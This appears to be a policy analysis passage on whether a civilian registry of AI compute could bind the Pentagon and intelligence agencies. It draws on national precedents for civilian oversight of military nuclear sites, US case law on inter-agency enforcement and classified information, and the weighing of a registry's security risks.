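AWE makes Britain's nuclear warheads at two sites west of London, Aldermaston and Burghfield. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 requires the operator of a nuclear site to have a license. The act does not bind the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence needs no license for sites it runs itself. But by the 1990s the contractor Hunting-BRAE was managing the warhead sites, and the civilian inspectorate licensed it from July 1, 1997. Defense minister John Spellar told Parliament that this would bring the sites under the same regime as civil nuclear sites, with regular inspections to provide "independent assurance" of safety (Hansard, 1997).

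The inspectorate has since become the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). AWE now holds the licenses, although the ministry owns the sites and has also owned the company since July 2021. The Atomic Weapons Establishment Act of 1991 excludes warhead design from ONR's role, and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), a body inside the ministry, regulates it instead. For example, if AWE's workers lift a warhead component with a crane, ONR can ask whether the crane and the procedure are safe. DNSR is responsible for asking whether the designers should have chosen an explosive that better survives a fall.

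In some places, a fence separates the two regulators' jurisdictions. At Devonport, in Plymouth, the company Babcock has an ONR license for the dockyard where it refits nuclear submarines, while the Navy runs the base next door under DNSR's supervision.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) needs agreement from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) before it takes certain steps. AWE asked to begin testing a new building for assembling and dismantling warheads, before bringing in any nuclear material. ONR staff reviewed the request, found no safety shortfall that would prevent agreement, and recommended approval. A refusal would have delayed part of Britain's weapons program.

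ONR also investigated and prosecuted AWE after an electrical incident injured an employee at Aldermaston on June 27, 2017. AWE pleaded guilty, and the court fined it £1 million plus about £26,000 in costs (ONR, 2018). Two years later, a flash from a 415-volt source at the same site narrowly missed a contractor, which cost AWE another £660,000, according to ONR's *AWE pleads guilty to Health and Safety offence* (2020).

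Neither case involved radiation, and both accidents could have happened in any factory. They show that a civilian regulator can investigate inside a warhead site and punish the operator, but not that it would win a dispute over warhead production. An enforcement notice from October 2024 was more closely related to weapons work. Workers had damaged an explosive component while assembling it for a test, and ONR required AWE to improve its planning and supervision. UK Defence Journal's *AWE resolves safety notice over explosive handling breach* reports that inspectors visited regularly and watched the new procedures in use before they were satisfied.

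Britain now plans to give the civilian regulator more military work. In November 2025, a government-appointed taskforce recommended that DNSR merge with ONR, citing "fragmented and duplicative oversight" (UK government, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2025). The taskforce had already found DNSR short of resources in its interim report (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025). The government accepted all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

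The merger is meant to make civil and military nuclear projects faster and cheaper to build, not to make oversight more independent. The UK is also giving ONR a legal objective to further the government's growth, climate and national security goals. An inspector with that objective might find it harder to delay a warhead facility.

### France keeps two authorities

In France, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR) regulates civil nuclear activities and a defense authority, the ASND, regulates military ones. *Contrôle des activités nucléaires* (2025), a fact sheet from the association ARCEA/GAENA, describes this division. The ASND's head answers to the defense minister and the minister responsible for industry. The prime minister decides which installations count as secret, so neither authority can expand its own jurisdiction. Some large sites, such as Cadarache, contain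 both civil and secret installations.

Until the end of 2024, the two authorities drew on the same experts, at an institute called IRSN. Its director told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that it had 1,800 experts and researchers. It spent 25% to 30% of its resources supporting the civilian authority and about 40% on research. Most of the rest went to supporting other public bodies, including the ASND.

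On January 1, 2025, France merged its civilian nuclear regulator with nearly all of IRSN to create the ASNR (ASNR, 2026). A decree of January 3 moved IRSN's directorate of defense experts to the defense minister, according to ASNR's *Les actualités réglementaires* (2026). The directorate must still give the ASNR technical support, but the people who assess military nuclear safety now work for the ministry that uses the weapons and submarines.

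It is too early to tell whether their advice has changed. For a compute registry, the main lesson of the French case is that a civilian office that borrows cleared inspectors from a joint pool could lose them in a reorganization unrelated to its work.

### Russia's civilian inspectors and the Defense Ministry

Russia gave its civilian regulator, Gosatomnadzor, the broadest formal authority of all. On December 31, 1991, days after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to supervise all nuclear material, whether for peaceful or military purposes. He repeated the order in 1992 and 1993. But the Defense Ministry blocked the inspectors, according to *Defense Ministry Oversees Itself* (Filonov 1996), an article by a former commander of a military unit that handled nuclear weapons. On July 26, 1995, Yeltsin gave in and withdrew Gosatomnadzor's authority over nuclear weapons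 and military reactors, and the ministry's own inspectorate took over.

The formal reason was the need to protect state secrets, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2003). Bellona calls this an excuse, because the civilian inspectors for military sites were retired officers and admirals with the same clearances as the people they inspected. (It dates the withdrawal to the 1993 order, but Filonov and news reports from the time put it in 1995.)

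Colonel-General Yevgeny Maslin, whose directorate looked after the warheads, argued that the civilian inspectors lacked experience and wanted oversight without responsibility. Filonov replied that the inspectors' chief had spent 37 years in Maslin's directorate and units under it, and that many of the staff had also come from there. On responsibility, he said that a boiler inspector is not to blame when someone else misuses a gas cylinder. Maslin also claimed that no outside agency oversaw American nuclear weapons. That was true of warheads in military hands, but by 1995 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had been checking the plants that made them for about six years.

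Gosatomnadzor's head, Yuri Vishnevsky, worried most about how the military stored and transported submarine fuel, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Watchdog Worried* (1995). His agency had just lost part of its jurisdiction, so he was not neutral, but he knew more about the fuel than most outsiders.

The Russian Federation's *Federal Law No.170 on the Use of Atomic Energy* (November 1995) left out nuclear weapons and military reactors. Other federal laws were supposed to cover them, but Kudrik (1997) found that Russia had not passed any. When the Defense Ministry's inspectorate asked for the power to issue licenses, the Justice Ministry refused because it considered the inspectorate not competent to issue them. As a result, for a time nobody could lawfully license a military nuclear site.

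The exclusion also spread beyond weapons. After new licensing rules in July 1997, Gosatomnadzor had to suspend inspections at shipyards dismantling retired nuclear submarines, because the submarines' reactors still counted as military. In 1999 the government made the atomic energy ministry responsible for licensing the dismantling, although the ministry was also in charge of carrying it out.

The 1995 order's effect on safety is much harder to judge. Filonov cited thefts of submarine fuel from the Northern Fleet, but the best-known ones happened in 1993, when the civilian inspectors still formally had authority. Since the Defense Ministry had kept them out for years, the order may have changed little inside the bases.

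A compute registry could fail the same way if a president ordered it to cover every military cluster but the Pentagon did not let inspectors in. The public would then wrongly believe that someone was counting the chips.

### India withdraws a whole laboratory

India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), founded in 1983, was never very independent. It answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also ran the department that owned the nuclear plants. India's national auditor, the CAG, called the AERB "merely a subordinate authority" in *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012).

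Even so, the AERB reviewed research reactors, fuel plants and waste stores at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), the laboratory behind India's nuclear weapons, between 1983 and 2000, according to its *Safety Review of BARC Facilities*. For a fuel reprocessing plant at Kalpakkam, on the southeast coast, the AERB set up 13 specialist groups to study hazards from earthquakes to fire. That review started late because BARC was already building the plant when it asked for approval.

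An informal understanding kept the weapons work itself off limits. Ramachandran reported in the magazine *Frontline* that when the AERB asked to visit the division that shaped plutonium into weapon cores, it heard excuses such as maintenance. Former AERB chairman A. Gopalakrishnan once asked to apply safety procedures to the nuclear submarine project. His letter apparently came back with a note that the board should assume no such project existed.

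India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. On April 25, 2000, the head of the atomic energy department signed a confidential memorandum that removed all of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) from the oversight of the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB). An internal committee appointed by BARC's director would oversee safety instead. The government told parliament that it wanted to ensure "safety in strategic activities" and was following other nuclear-weapon states, according to the Lok Sabha's *Bhabha Atomic Research Centre* (2000). BARC would still have to follow the AERB's safety codes and its radiation limits for the public. S. P. Sukhatme, the AERB's chairman at the time, said the change removed some "fuzziness".

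The comparison with other countries was selective. Britain had put its warhead factories under a civilian license only three years earlier, and the United States had an outside board that held public hearings, while India would not name its committee's members.

Ramachandran objected mainly that most of BARC's work was civilian. The memorandum removed waste plants, a sewage treatment facility and a mountain laboratory for cosmic rays along with the weapons work. He also doubted that the memorandum was legal, because the AERB's powers came from a published government order and the law required new rules to go before parliament. The commission's secretary replied that the Atomic Energy Act gave the government enough freedom.

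An accident at Kalpakkam on January 21, 2003, is the best evidence of what followed. *Safety First?* (Ramana and Kumar, 2010) describes how a valve failed and highly radioactive waste entered an area where employees were collecting a sample of less radioactive waste. No radiation monitor warned them, and six workers received high doses. A safety committee recommended shutting the plant down, but BARC kept it running. The workers' union wrote to the director, went on strike months later and finally told the press. BARC's director then called it the laboratory's worst case of radiation exposure. According to Outlook's *An Accidental Incident*, when he was asked why there had been no monitors, he said BARC could not afford to put them everywhere.

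The withdrawal is hard to blame for the accident, because the AERB had approved the plant's start with radioactive fuel in September 1998, so its reviewers had probably accepted a plant without those monitors. The withdrawal mattered more after the accident, because once BARC had rejected its own committee's advice, no outside regulator had the authority to close the plant. The public learned what had happened only because of the union.

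BARC later saw that some of its work belonged with the civilian regulator. In 2004 it was preparing to hand the safety review of a new power reactor design to the AERB, according to Business Standard's *BARC to hand over nuclear project*. A law passed in December 2025 finally gave the AERB a statutory basis. The law also allows exemptions from oversight for national defense and security, as Down To Earth's *Atomic juncture* notes.

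### The private plants that serve the US Navy

The closest match to a contractor-run classified AI cluster is the pair of private plants that make the Navy's reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium. BWX Technologies runs the one in Lynchburg, Virginia, and its subsidiary Nuclear Fuel Services runs the one in Erwin, Tennessee. Companies need an NRC license to possess that uranium, even when the Navy is the only customer, but the Navy's own reactors do not need one. According to *The NRC and The DOE*, a speech by the NRC's then chairman (Jackson, 1998), the NRC reviews new naval reactor designs by agreement, but the Navy's reactor program makes the decisions.

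The NRC deals with secrecy by granting its inspectors security clearances, stationing some of them permanently at the two plants and keeping classified files in its own secure storage. The inspectors check that the uranium cannot start an accidental chain reaction, that the guards can protect it and that the company's records match the material on hand. They have to see classified equipment to do this, but they don't approve the design of the fuel. The NRC publishes many of its safety findings but withholds classified and security details.

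Companies also have to show the NRC how they will protect secrets. Jackson mentions that a company planning to enrich uranium with lasers had sent NRC staff its "classified matter protection plan" before it applied for a license. A cloud company could file a similar plan with a registry office, explaining which rooms hold secret machines, who may enter and how an inspector could count the racks without seeing a screen.

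Clearances let civilian regulators into military sites, but they don't solve the problem of public trust. In 2004 the NRC stopped publishing most documents about the Tennessee plant because of the Navy's security concerns. In March 2006 about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there, which could have started a chain reaction and killed a worker. The public did not find out until 2007. Members of Congress protested, and the NRC released many of the files. NRC inspectors had known about the leak all along, so oversight had continued under secrecy, but outsiders had been unable to judge it.

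The NRC has been willing to interrupt military production. In early 2010, after a series of safety problems, Nuclear Fuel Services kept several production lines shut, including one that made fuel for the Navy, until the NRC agreed that each could restart.

The NRC also licenses the reactor that makes tritium for warheads, which need regular refills because half of the gas decays in about 12 years. In 1998, Jackson said only that such a license was possible. The NRC granted it in 2002, and the next year the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, began placing tritium-producing rods in its Watts Bar reactor. The NRC judges whether the reactor is safe with the rods inside, but it doesn't judge how much tritium the country needs. The Energy Department then extracts the gas at its own plant, which is outside the NRC's authority.

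The NRC's authority doesn't extend to the Energy Department's defense facilities, partly because Congress bars the NRC from using its funds to license them. The department's own weapons plants therefore don't need an NRC license, while a company-owned fuel plant can need one for secret military work. Congress had to lift the ban for one project, a planned department plant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into fuel for commercial reactors.

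The same rule for AI would let a civilian office register Amazon's classified cloud regions but not the El Capitan supercomputer. The rule would still cover many of the agencies' chips, since they probably rent most of them.

Moving a government plant under a civilian regulator can be slow and expensive. In 1992 Congress leased the Energy Department's two uranium enrichment plants to a new government corporation and told the NRC to regulate them. The NRC took over only in March 1997, at an estimated transition cost of $301 million for the department and the corporation. Jackson attributed the delay mainly to the plants' failure to meet the department's own rules and the corporation's inadequate first application. About half the money went on upgrades to meet those existing rules. Setting up a chip registry might also reveal poor records, though it would not require new pipes or alarms.

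### Why some authority lasted

| | Civilian authority | Who runs the sites | Legal basis | Is weapons or reactor design excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, warhead sites | Since 1997 | A company | Act of Parliament | Yes |
| United States, naval fuel plants | For decades | Companies | Act of Congress | Yes |
| Russia, military sites | Withdrawn in 1995 | Mostly the armed forces | Presidential orders | No |
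| India, BARC | Withdrawn in 2000 | A government laboratory | Government order | Only informally |

Having a company hold the license seems to help a great deal, because a regulator can fine the company or suspend its license without giving orders to a general. The company can be government-owned, as AWE is in Britain and TVA is in the United States, but both are legally separate from the ministry or department they serve. The armed forces can also hold licenses if the subject is routine enough. For example, the NRC licenses the US Air Force and Navy to use radioactive material in hospitals, laboratories and equipment.

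Limiting what the regulator covers probably matters about as much. ONR does not regulate warhead design and the NRC does not regulate naval fuel design, so neither has to second-guess the military on how a weapon or a submarine should perform. Yeltsin's orders excluded nothing, which gave the Defense Ministry a reason to resist them entirely. The equivalent for a registry would be to count chips and leave models and missions to others.

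Cleared inspectors are necessary but clearly not sufficient. Russia's had clearances and decades of military service, and the ministry still kept them out.

A military regulator can strengthen civilian oversight or make it easier to remove. In Britain, DNSR covers what ONR cannot, so warhead design is still supervised even though ONR's license leaves it out. In Russia, the Defense Ministry's inspectorate gave Yeltsin an obvious replacement for the civilian one. The difference may be that British law gives each regulator its own subject. Yeltsin had granted the civilian inspectorate's authority by order and could cancel it the same way, and in India one memorandum was enough to remove BARC from the AERB's oversight. A British minister or an American president who wanted the same result would have to get around a statute.

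Four arrangements, two that lasted and two that did not, cannot show which feature made an arrangement last. Both that lasted have a company as license holder, cover a narrow subject and rest on a statute, but both are also in countries with strong courts and legislatures. Russia withdrew its regulator's authority during the near-collapse of its state, and India did so two years after openly becoming a nuclear power. Either government might have withdrawn the authority however carefully it was drafted.

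Nuclear safety regulation also has a local constituency that a compute registry would lack. An accident at Burghfield could contaminate nearby homes, so residents, workers and their members of parliament all have reason to want an outside inspector. A secret AI cluster might bother its neighbors with noise and higher electricity bills, but declaring its chips would not reduce that harm. Legislators and foreign governments would have the most interest in an accurate count.

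## Could a US civilian agency bind the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies?

Congress could almost certainly require the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to register their AI clusters with a civilian office. It is much less certain that the office could make them comply. The registry office, the Pentagon and the government's lawyers would all work for the same president, who also controls access to classified information.

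### The law must name federal agencies

Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the government, so a registry law would need clear language binding federal agencies. Congress included such language in the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal law on hazardous waste, which expressly binds federal agencies to the same extent as private persons.

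States face the same rule, and the Supreme Court applied it strictly in *Hancock v. Train* (1976). Kentucky had told federal sites, including the Army's Fort Knox and Fort Campbell, to get state air-pollution permits. The Clean Air Act made federal facilities comply with state air-pollution "requirements", but the Court held that this word covered emission limits and did not clearly cover permits. A year later Congress amended the act to include permits and "any recordkeeping or reporting requirement". A state registry could not bind the Pentagon unless Congress passed a law with similar words.

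States have more freedom to regulate the Pentagon's contractors, as long as they treat those contractors like everyone else. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for sick workers to claim compensation, because it applied only to people doing federal work at the Hanford nuclear site. In 1990, a divided Court upheld a North Dakota rule that required out-of-state suppliers to report each month how much liquor they shipped to military bases. The state wanted to know whether cheap liquor was leaking from the bases into its own market. The ruling suggests that a state could ask chip sellers for similar reports. But federal secrecy law would override a state's demand for classified information, which the liquor reports did not involve.

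### One agency enforcing against another

In the 1980s the Justice Department argued that the EPA could not sue another executive agency. It reasoned that courts settle disputes between genuine opponents, which two agencies under one president are not. It also objected to the EPA giving other agencies orders before the president or his staff had a chance to settle the matter. Critics dispute this view, and the Supreme Court had already ruled in 1974 on a special prosecutor's demand for President Nixon's tapes, although both men belonged to the executive branch.

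Fines were a separate problem. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past hazardous-waste violations at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly agreed to such fines. Congress responded that October by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which allowed fines under RCRA and let the EPA issue orders to federal sites, including military ones, as it would to a private company. An order becomes final only after the agency receiving it has had a chance to confer with the EPA's administrator. In 1997 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which settles legal questions for the executive branch, concluded that the EPA could also fine the Pentagon under the Clean Air Act. The office saw no constitutional obstacle, since the president could still resolve any dispute before it reached a court.

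The EPA's power to issue orders to the Pentagon has proved limited. In 2007 the EPA ordered cleanups at Fort Meade in Maryland, McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey and Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The Pentagon disputed the orders and went to the Justice Department, which confirmed in December 2008 that the EPA had the authority to issue them. But the EPA could not take the Pentagon to court, and the Air Force did not sign a cleanup agreement for Tyndall until 2013.

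### Who controls the secrets?

A registrar who wants to inspect a secret cluster needs a security clearance, and the executive branch decides who gets one. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine refit site, lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that a civilian appeals board could not review whether the refusal was justified. It said the president's authority over classified information comes mainly from his constitutional role as commander in chief and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

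*Egan* leaves room for Congress to legislate on secrets, though government lawyers often cite it as if it left none. The opinion describes courts as reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress has legislated on secrets since 1946, when it created a special category of classified nuclear information, and it has given the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board a right of access to the weapons complex. A registry law could require the Pentagon to process inspectors' clearances within 90 days and to treat their work as a valid reason to see the chips. The president could still claim that a particular disclosure would interfere with his constitutional duties, and no court has drawn a clear line between his power and Congress's.

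The Constitution lets Congress raise armies, make rules for the armed forces and decide what the government may spend. Congress cannot fund an army for more than two years at a time, so the Pentagon must regularly ask for more money. Congress also requires many reports from the Pentagon every year, and nobody seriously argues that all of these requirements are unconstitutional. But when signing defense bills, presidents of both parties have issued statements reserving a right to withhold some of the information.

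A duty to report chips would be fairly secure legally, because it would not restrict how commanders use them. A president could much more easily resist a power to halt a training run during a war.

### Who controls the registry office?

Congress used to shield some regulators from presidential pressure by setting up commissions whose members the president could remove only for serious failings. A registry could have been set up this way, but these commissions have lost much of their independence since the start of 2025.

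On February 18, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that requires independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review. It also bars government employees from advancing a legal interpretation that contradicts that of the president or the attorney general. If the registry's lawyers thought the law covered an Army cluster and the attorney general disagreed, the order would require them to drop the argument.

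The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed the main legal protection as well. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because her service was inconsistent with his priorities, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." On June 29, the Court held 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional. The majority considered the FTC's rulemaking, case decisions and lawsuits against companies to be executive power, and held that officials who exercise such power must answer to the president. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

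The ruling formally concerns only the FTC, and on the same day the Court upheld similar protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service nevertheless expects that the president can now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will. The same would almost certainly apply to a registry commission that could fine cloud companies.

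An office that only counted government chips and advised Congress might have a better claim to protection. The Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, but it did not define "executive power". It also did not decide whether Congress may protect lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints, such as a chief inspector.

Congress can still control how an office works. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and voting rules, such as a supermajority that must include at least one member from the minority party. Quorum rules would be risky for a registry, given the Safety Board's empty seats.

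Congress could instead have GAO do the counting. GAO is Congress's own auditor, and its head can be removed by Congress but not by the president. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so GAO could not issue orders or fines. GAO can sue for records, but not for those about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. It has sued an official for records only once, over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case in 2002.

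### Groom Lake

The best American test of civilian law at a secret base involved the Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, that is popularly known as Area 51. The government repeatedly refused to acknowledge the site, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won’t review “state secrets” privilege in ‘Area 51’ case* (1998). Former workers said that the open burning of hazardous waste there had poisoned them.

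In 1994 the workers and their families sued under RCRA, which lets private people sue to enforce it. Helen Frost, a worker's widow, was the lead plaintiff against the Air Force and wanted a judge to stop the burning and impose penalties. Stella Kasza was the lead plaintiff in a case against Carol Browner, the head of the EPA, for failing to enforce the law at the base. RCRA requires every federal agency to give the EPA an inventory of its hazardous-waste sites every two years, and it requires the EPA to inspect federal waste facilities every year. The results are supposed to be public.

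Kasza's suit got inspectors onto the base. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Doe v. Browner*, EPA staff inspected it between December 6, 1994 and March 10, 1995. The Air Force handed over its inventory on March 3. In May the two agencies signed an agreement under which the EPA would inspect every year, the Air Force would keep giving EPA staff access to the site and to classified information, and the EPA would protect what it learned. Nevada's environmental department also received the classified results.

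Judge Philip Pro read the inventory and the inspection report in private and found that the EPA had done a thorough job. He dismissed the claims about inspection and inventory because the workers had already got what they asked for, "no doubt because of" their lawsuit.

The workers still could not read either document, because the Air Force had classified both. The EPA argued that RCRA could not require it to publish secrets. Pro disagreed, because Congress had made an exception for trade secrets but none for classified information. Congress had instead let the president exempt a federal site from any of the law's requirements if this was in the "paramount interest of the United States". Unless the president did so, the EPA would have to publish.

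On September 29, 1995, President Bill Clinton signed an exemption that covered only rules requiring the disclosure of classified information about the site to unauthorized people (Federal Register, 1995). The Air Force therefore still had to file its inventories and let the inspectors in.

Frost's suit against the Air Force failed completely. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep military secrets out of court. She claimed it for ten kinds of information, including program names, budgets and "security sensitive environmental data". In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit accepted that even harmless-looking facts could be secret if an enemy could combine them into a fuller picture. The judges studied classified statements in private and concluded that the very subject of Frost's suit was a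 state secret. No court ever decided whether the Air Force had burned hazardous waste.

Frost argued that Congress replaced the privilege when it gave the president a formal way to exempt sites. The Ninth Circuit rejected this because the exemption lifts a legal duty, while the privilege only lets the government withhold evidence. A registry law with its own exemption clause would therefore not stop the Pentagon from also using the privilege, unless Congress said so.

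The same Justice Department lawyers defended the EPA and the Air Force. The plaintiffs objected that one client was investigating the other, but the court saw no reason to disqualify the lawyers. A registry office in a dispute with the Pentagon could also end up with the same lawyers as the Pentagon.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1998. Presidents kept renewing the one-year exemption. Bush (2002), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the United States Air Force Operating Location*, notified Congress of the renewal he had signed in September 2001. A 2003 renewal on the government site govinfo has nearly the same wording.

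Groom Lake is a good precedent for a registry's power to list and inspect, but a poor one for its power to publish or punish. Cleared civilians inspected one of the most secret bases in the country, apparently without disclosing any secrets. But the EPA acted only after people sued because they believed the waste had made them ill, and unregistered chips would not give anyone the same grounds to sue.

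Presidents still use exemptions of this kind. On April 20, 2026, Trump exempted Air Force jet training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from part of the Clean Water Act. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026) names the environmental lawsuit that challenged the training. A president would probably use an exemption clause in a registry law the same way, to answer a lawsuit that the Pentagon might lose.

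### The Mississippi data centers

A current lawsuit is testing whether national security can protect a private company's data centers from civilian law. The defendant is xAI, which makes the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX. It runs gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus data centers there and across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued the company in April 2026, represented by two environmental law groups. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) summarizes the claim that xAI and a subsidiary installed and ran 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without an air permit. By June, the number was 57, according to court filings.

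The NAACP says the turbines emit smog-forming gases and fine particles that endanger people living nearby, and it wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits. xAI replied that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue and that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's suit against xAI as a plaintiff and dismiss it, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. It argued that the NAACP could not pursue the suit over the government's objection, and filed a supporting statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Stanley disclosed that Grok had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of combat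 in Iran. Stanley warned that if the suit closed the power plant, xAI would have less capacity to train future versions of Grok, and the military would suffer.

Stanley's warning is plausible, but it concerns only models that xAI has yet to train. The version that the Pentagon uses on its top-secret network presumably runs on separate machines, so closing the plant would not switch it off. The NAACP's demand is also narrower than a permanent shutdown, since xAI could keep running any turbines it got permits for. But getting those permits could take many months, and that delay would matter to a company competing to build the best model.

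The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt the government's own pollution sources, much as Clinton exempted Groom Lake. That exemption does not cover a private company's turbines, which may be why the Justice Department tried to take over the lawsuit instead.

So far the courts have sided with the NAACP. In October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30 she also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case and found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She wrote that people who bring citizen suits sue for themselves and "are not exercising the federal government's executive power."

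The suit was still going ahead in early November, and Brown had not decided whether xAI broke the law. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) describes a separate claim in which the government asks the court to declare that the government may end the suit. The government had also appealed to a federal court over the handling of its request to join, and asked that court to pause the case. In an October 12 brief supporting the pause, xAI said the military was relying on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The appeal may matter less now that Brown has let the government join.

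If Brown's view of citizen suits survives on appeal, Congress could let private parties enforce a registry law against companies even when the president objects. If the government wins, an administration could shield any commercial cluster with an important military customer from such suits, and most large AI developers now sell to the Pentagon or want to.

### What if the Pentagon refused to register a cluster?

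Suppose Congress has passed a registry law that expressly covers federal agencies. The law puts an office in the Commerce Department, with staff who hold security clearances, in charge of the registry, and it allows orders, fines, citizen suits and one-year presidential exemptions. The office learns from a chipmaker's sales report that the Army has bought 60,000 H100-equivalents, but the Army has not registered them.

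The office would first write to the secretary of defense and offer a classified channel for the answer, so secrecy alone would be a weak reason to withhold it. The Pentagon could still reply that the chips fell outside the law's definition of a cluster, or ignore the letter, as the Energy Department has ignored many of the Safety Board's requests.

If no registry entry arrived, the office could send inspectors to the base. Their clearances and the law would entitle them to enter, but the base commander could turn them away, and they could not force their way in. The Pentagon could also delay the inspection by questioning whether each inspector needed to see the site.

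The next step would be a formal order to register the chips within 30 days. The secretary of defense could ask to confer with the secretary of commerce, and the two might settle on an entry that lists the number of chips but no address. If they did not agree, the attorney general could interpret the law for both departments. The president could also tell the commerce secretary to withdraw the order, and dismiss a secretary who refused.

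An order that survived all this could lead to a fine. At $100,000 a day, 90 days of refusal would cost the Pentagon $9 million, about 0.001% of its yearly budget of roughly $1 trillion. The Pentagon would pay the Treasury, so the government as a whole would lose nothing. If the Pentagon did not pay, the office would need the Justice Department's help to collect.

The president could lawfully end the matter at any point by exempting the cluster for a year. Congress would then receive a notice, as it would have under section 834's old waiver for data centers. If the notice gave the number of chips, the exemption would do little harm to the registry.

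Without an exemption, the dispute might reach a court, but the office could not sue on its own. The Justice Department normally conducts lawsuits for executive agencies, and it would be unlikely to sue the Pentagon. Someone else would have to bring a citizen suit and show a concrete injury. Few people could point to harm from a missing registry entry comparable to breathing fumes from a nearby turbine. The law could help by entitling the public to a yearly total. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed voters to sue for information about a lobbying group's finances that they believed the law entitled them to see, so a journalist or researcher denied the total might also be able to sue.

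The Pentagon would then probably invoke the state secrets privilege. A suit limited to whether the Army had filed its entry would have a better chance than one about what the chips were doing. In the Groom Lake cases, Kasza could get results by complaining that no inspection had taken place, whereas Frost needed evidence about the waste itself. If the cluster's existence were secret, the privilege might block even the narrower suit.

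A judge who ruled against the Army would probably leave the cluster running. In the 1970s the Navy dropped bombs into the sea off Vieques, Puerto Rico, during training, without the water-pollution permit the law required. A judge ordered it to apply for one but let the training continue, and the Supreme Court approved that approach in 1982. A similar order would be enough for a registry, which needs only an entry for the cluster.

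The office would have more leverage if a cloud company owned the 60,000 chips and rented them to the Army. It could order the company to register and could fine it for refusing, provided the law overrode any secrecy clause in the company's contract. The Pentagon could still ask the president to have the order withdrawn. If a private group sued the company, the Justice Department could step in and cite national security, as it has done for xAI.

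Congress could act without the Justice Department or a judge. The armed services and intelligence committees could call the secretary of defense to a closed hearing, and a spending law could make the Army's next chip purchase conditional on registration. The president could veto the bill, but that would also hold up the rest of its funding. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld can face criminal charges, although prosecutors appear never to have brought any. Congress would have to consider a missing entry worth the risk of a fight over the defense budget, and a registry office could not force it to act.

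## Would listing military clusters give away secrets?

The danger of listing military clusters depends on what the registry records and who can read it. Rivals can already find most of the large buildings in satellite images, but a registry that recorded everything about every military cluster would be very valuable to a spy.

### The case for secrecy

A full registry could serve as a target list. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that a country at war would target the data centers that train and run its enemy's military AI, and compares them with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It also mentions cyberattacks, interference with supplies, and propaganda that feeds local anger about a data center or its power and water projects. For any of these attacks, a registry would show the attacker which of many similar buildings mattered most.

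The entries would also show which agencies were investing in AI. If an intelligence agency's holdings rose from 5,000 chips to 60,000 in a year, a rival would conclude that the agency had started a large AI program. Fast links between all the chips would suggest that the agency planned to train a model, and the rival could use the delivery dates to guess when the model might be ready.

Each of these facts might be harmless alone, but the Ninth Circuit accepted in the Groom Lake case that an enemy can combine harmless facts to uncover a secret. China may have had a chance to do this after hackers stole US personnel records. In September 2015 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The stolen files covered State Department employees but did not include the CIA's own staff records. Chinese officials could compare the files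 with the embassy's staff list and suspect that anyone missing from the files was a spy.

The same reasoning counts against leaving military clusters out of a public registry. A large data center missing from the registry would stand out, just as a data center without an EU energy label will.

### Would a civilian office keep the list safe?

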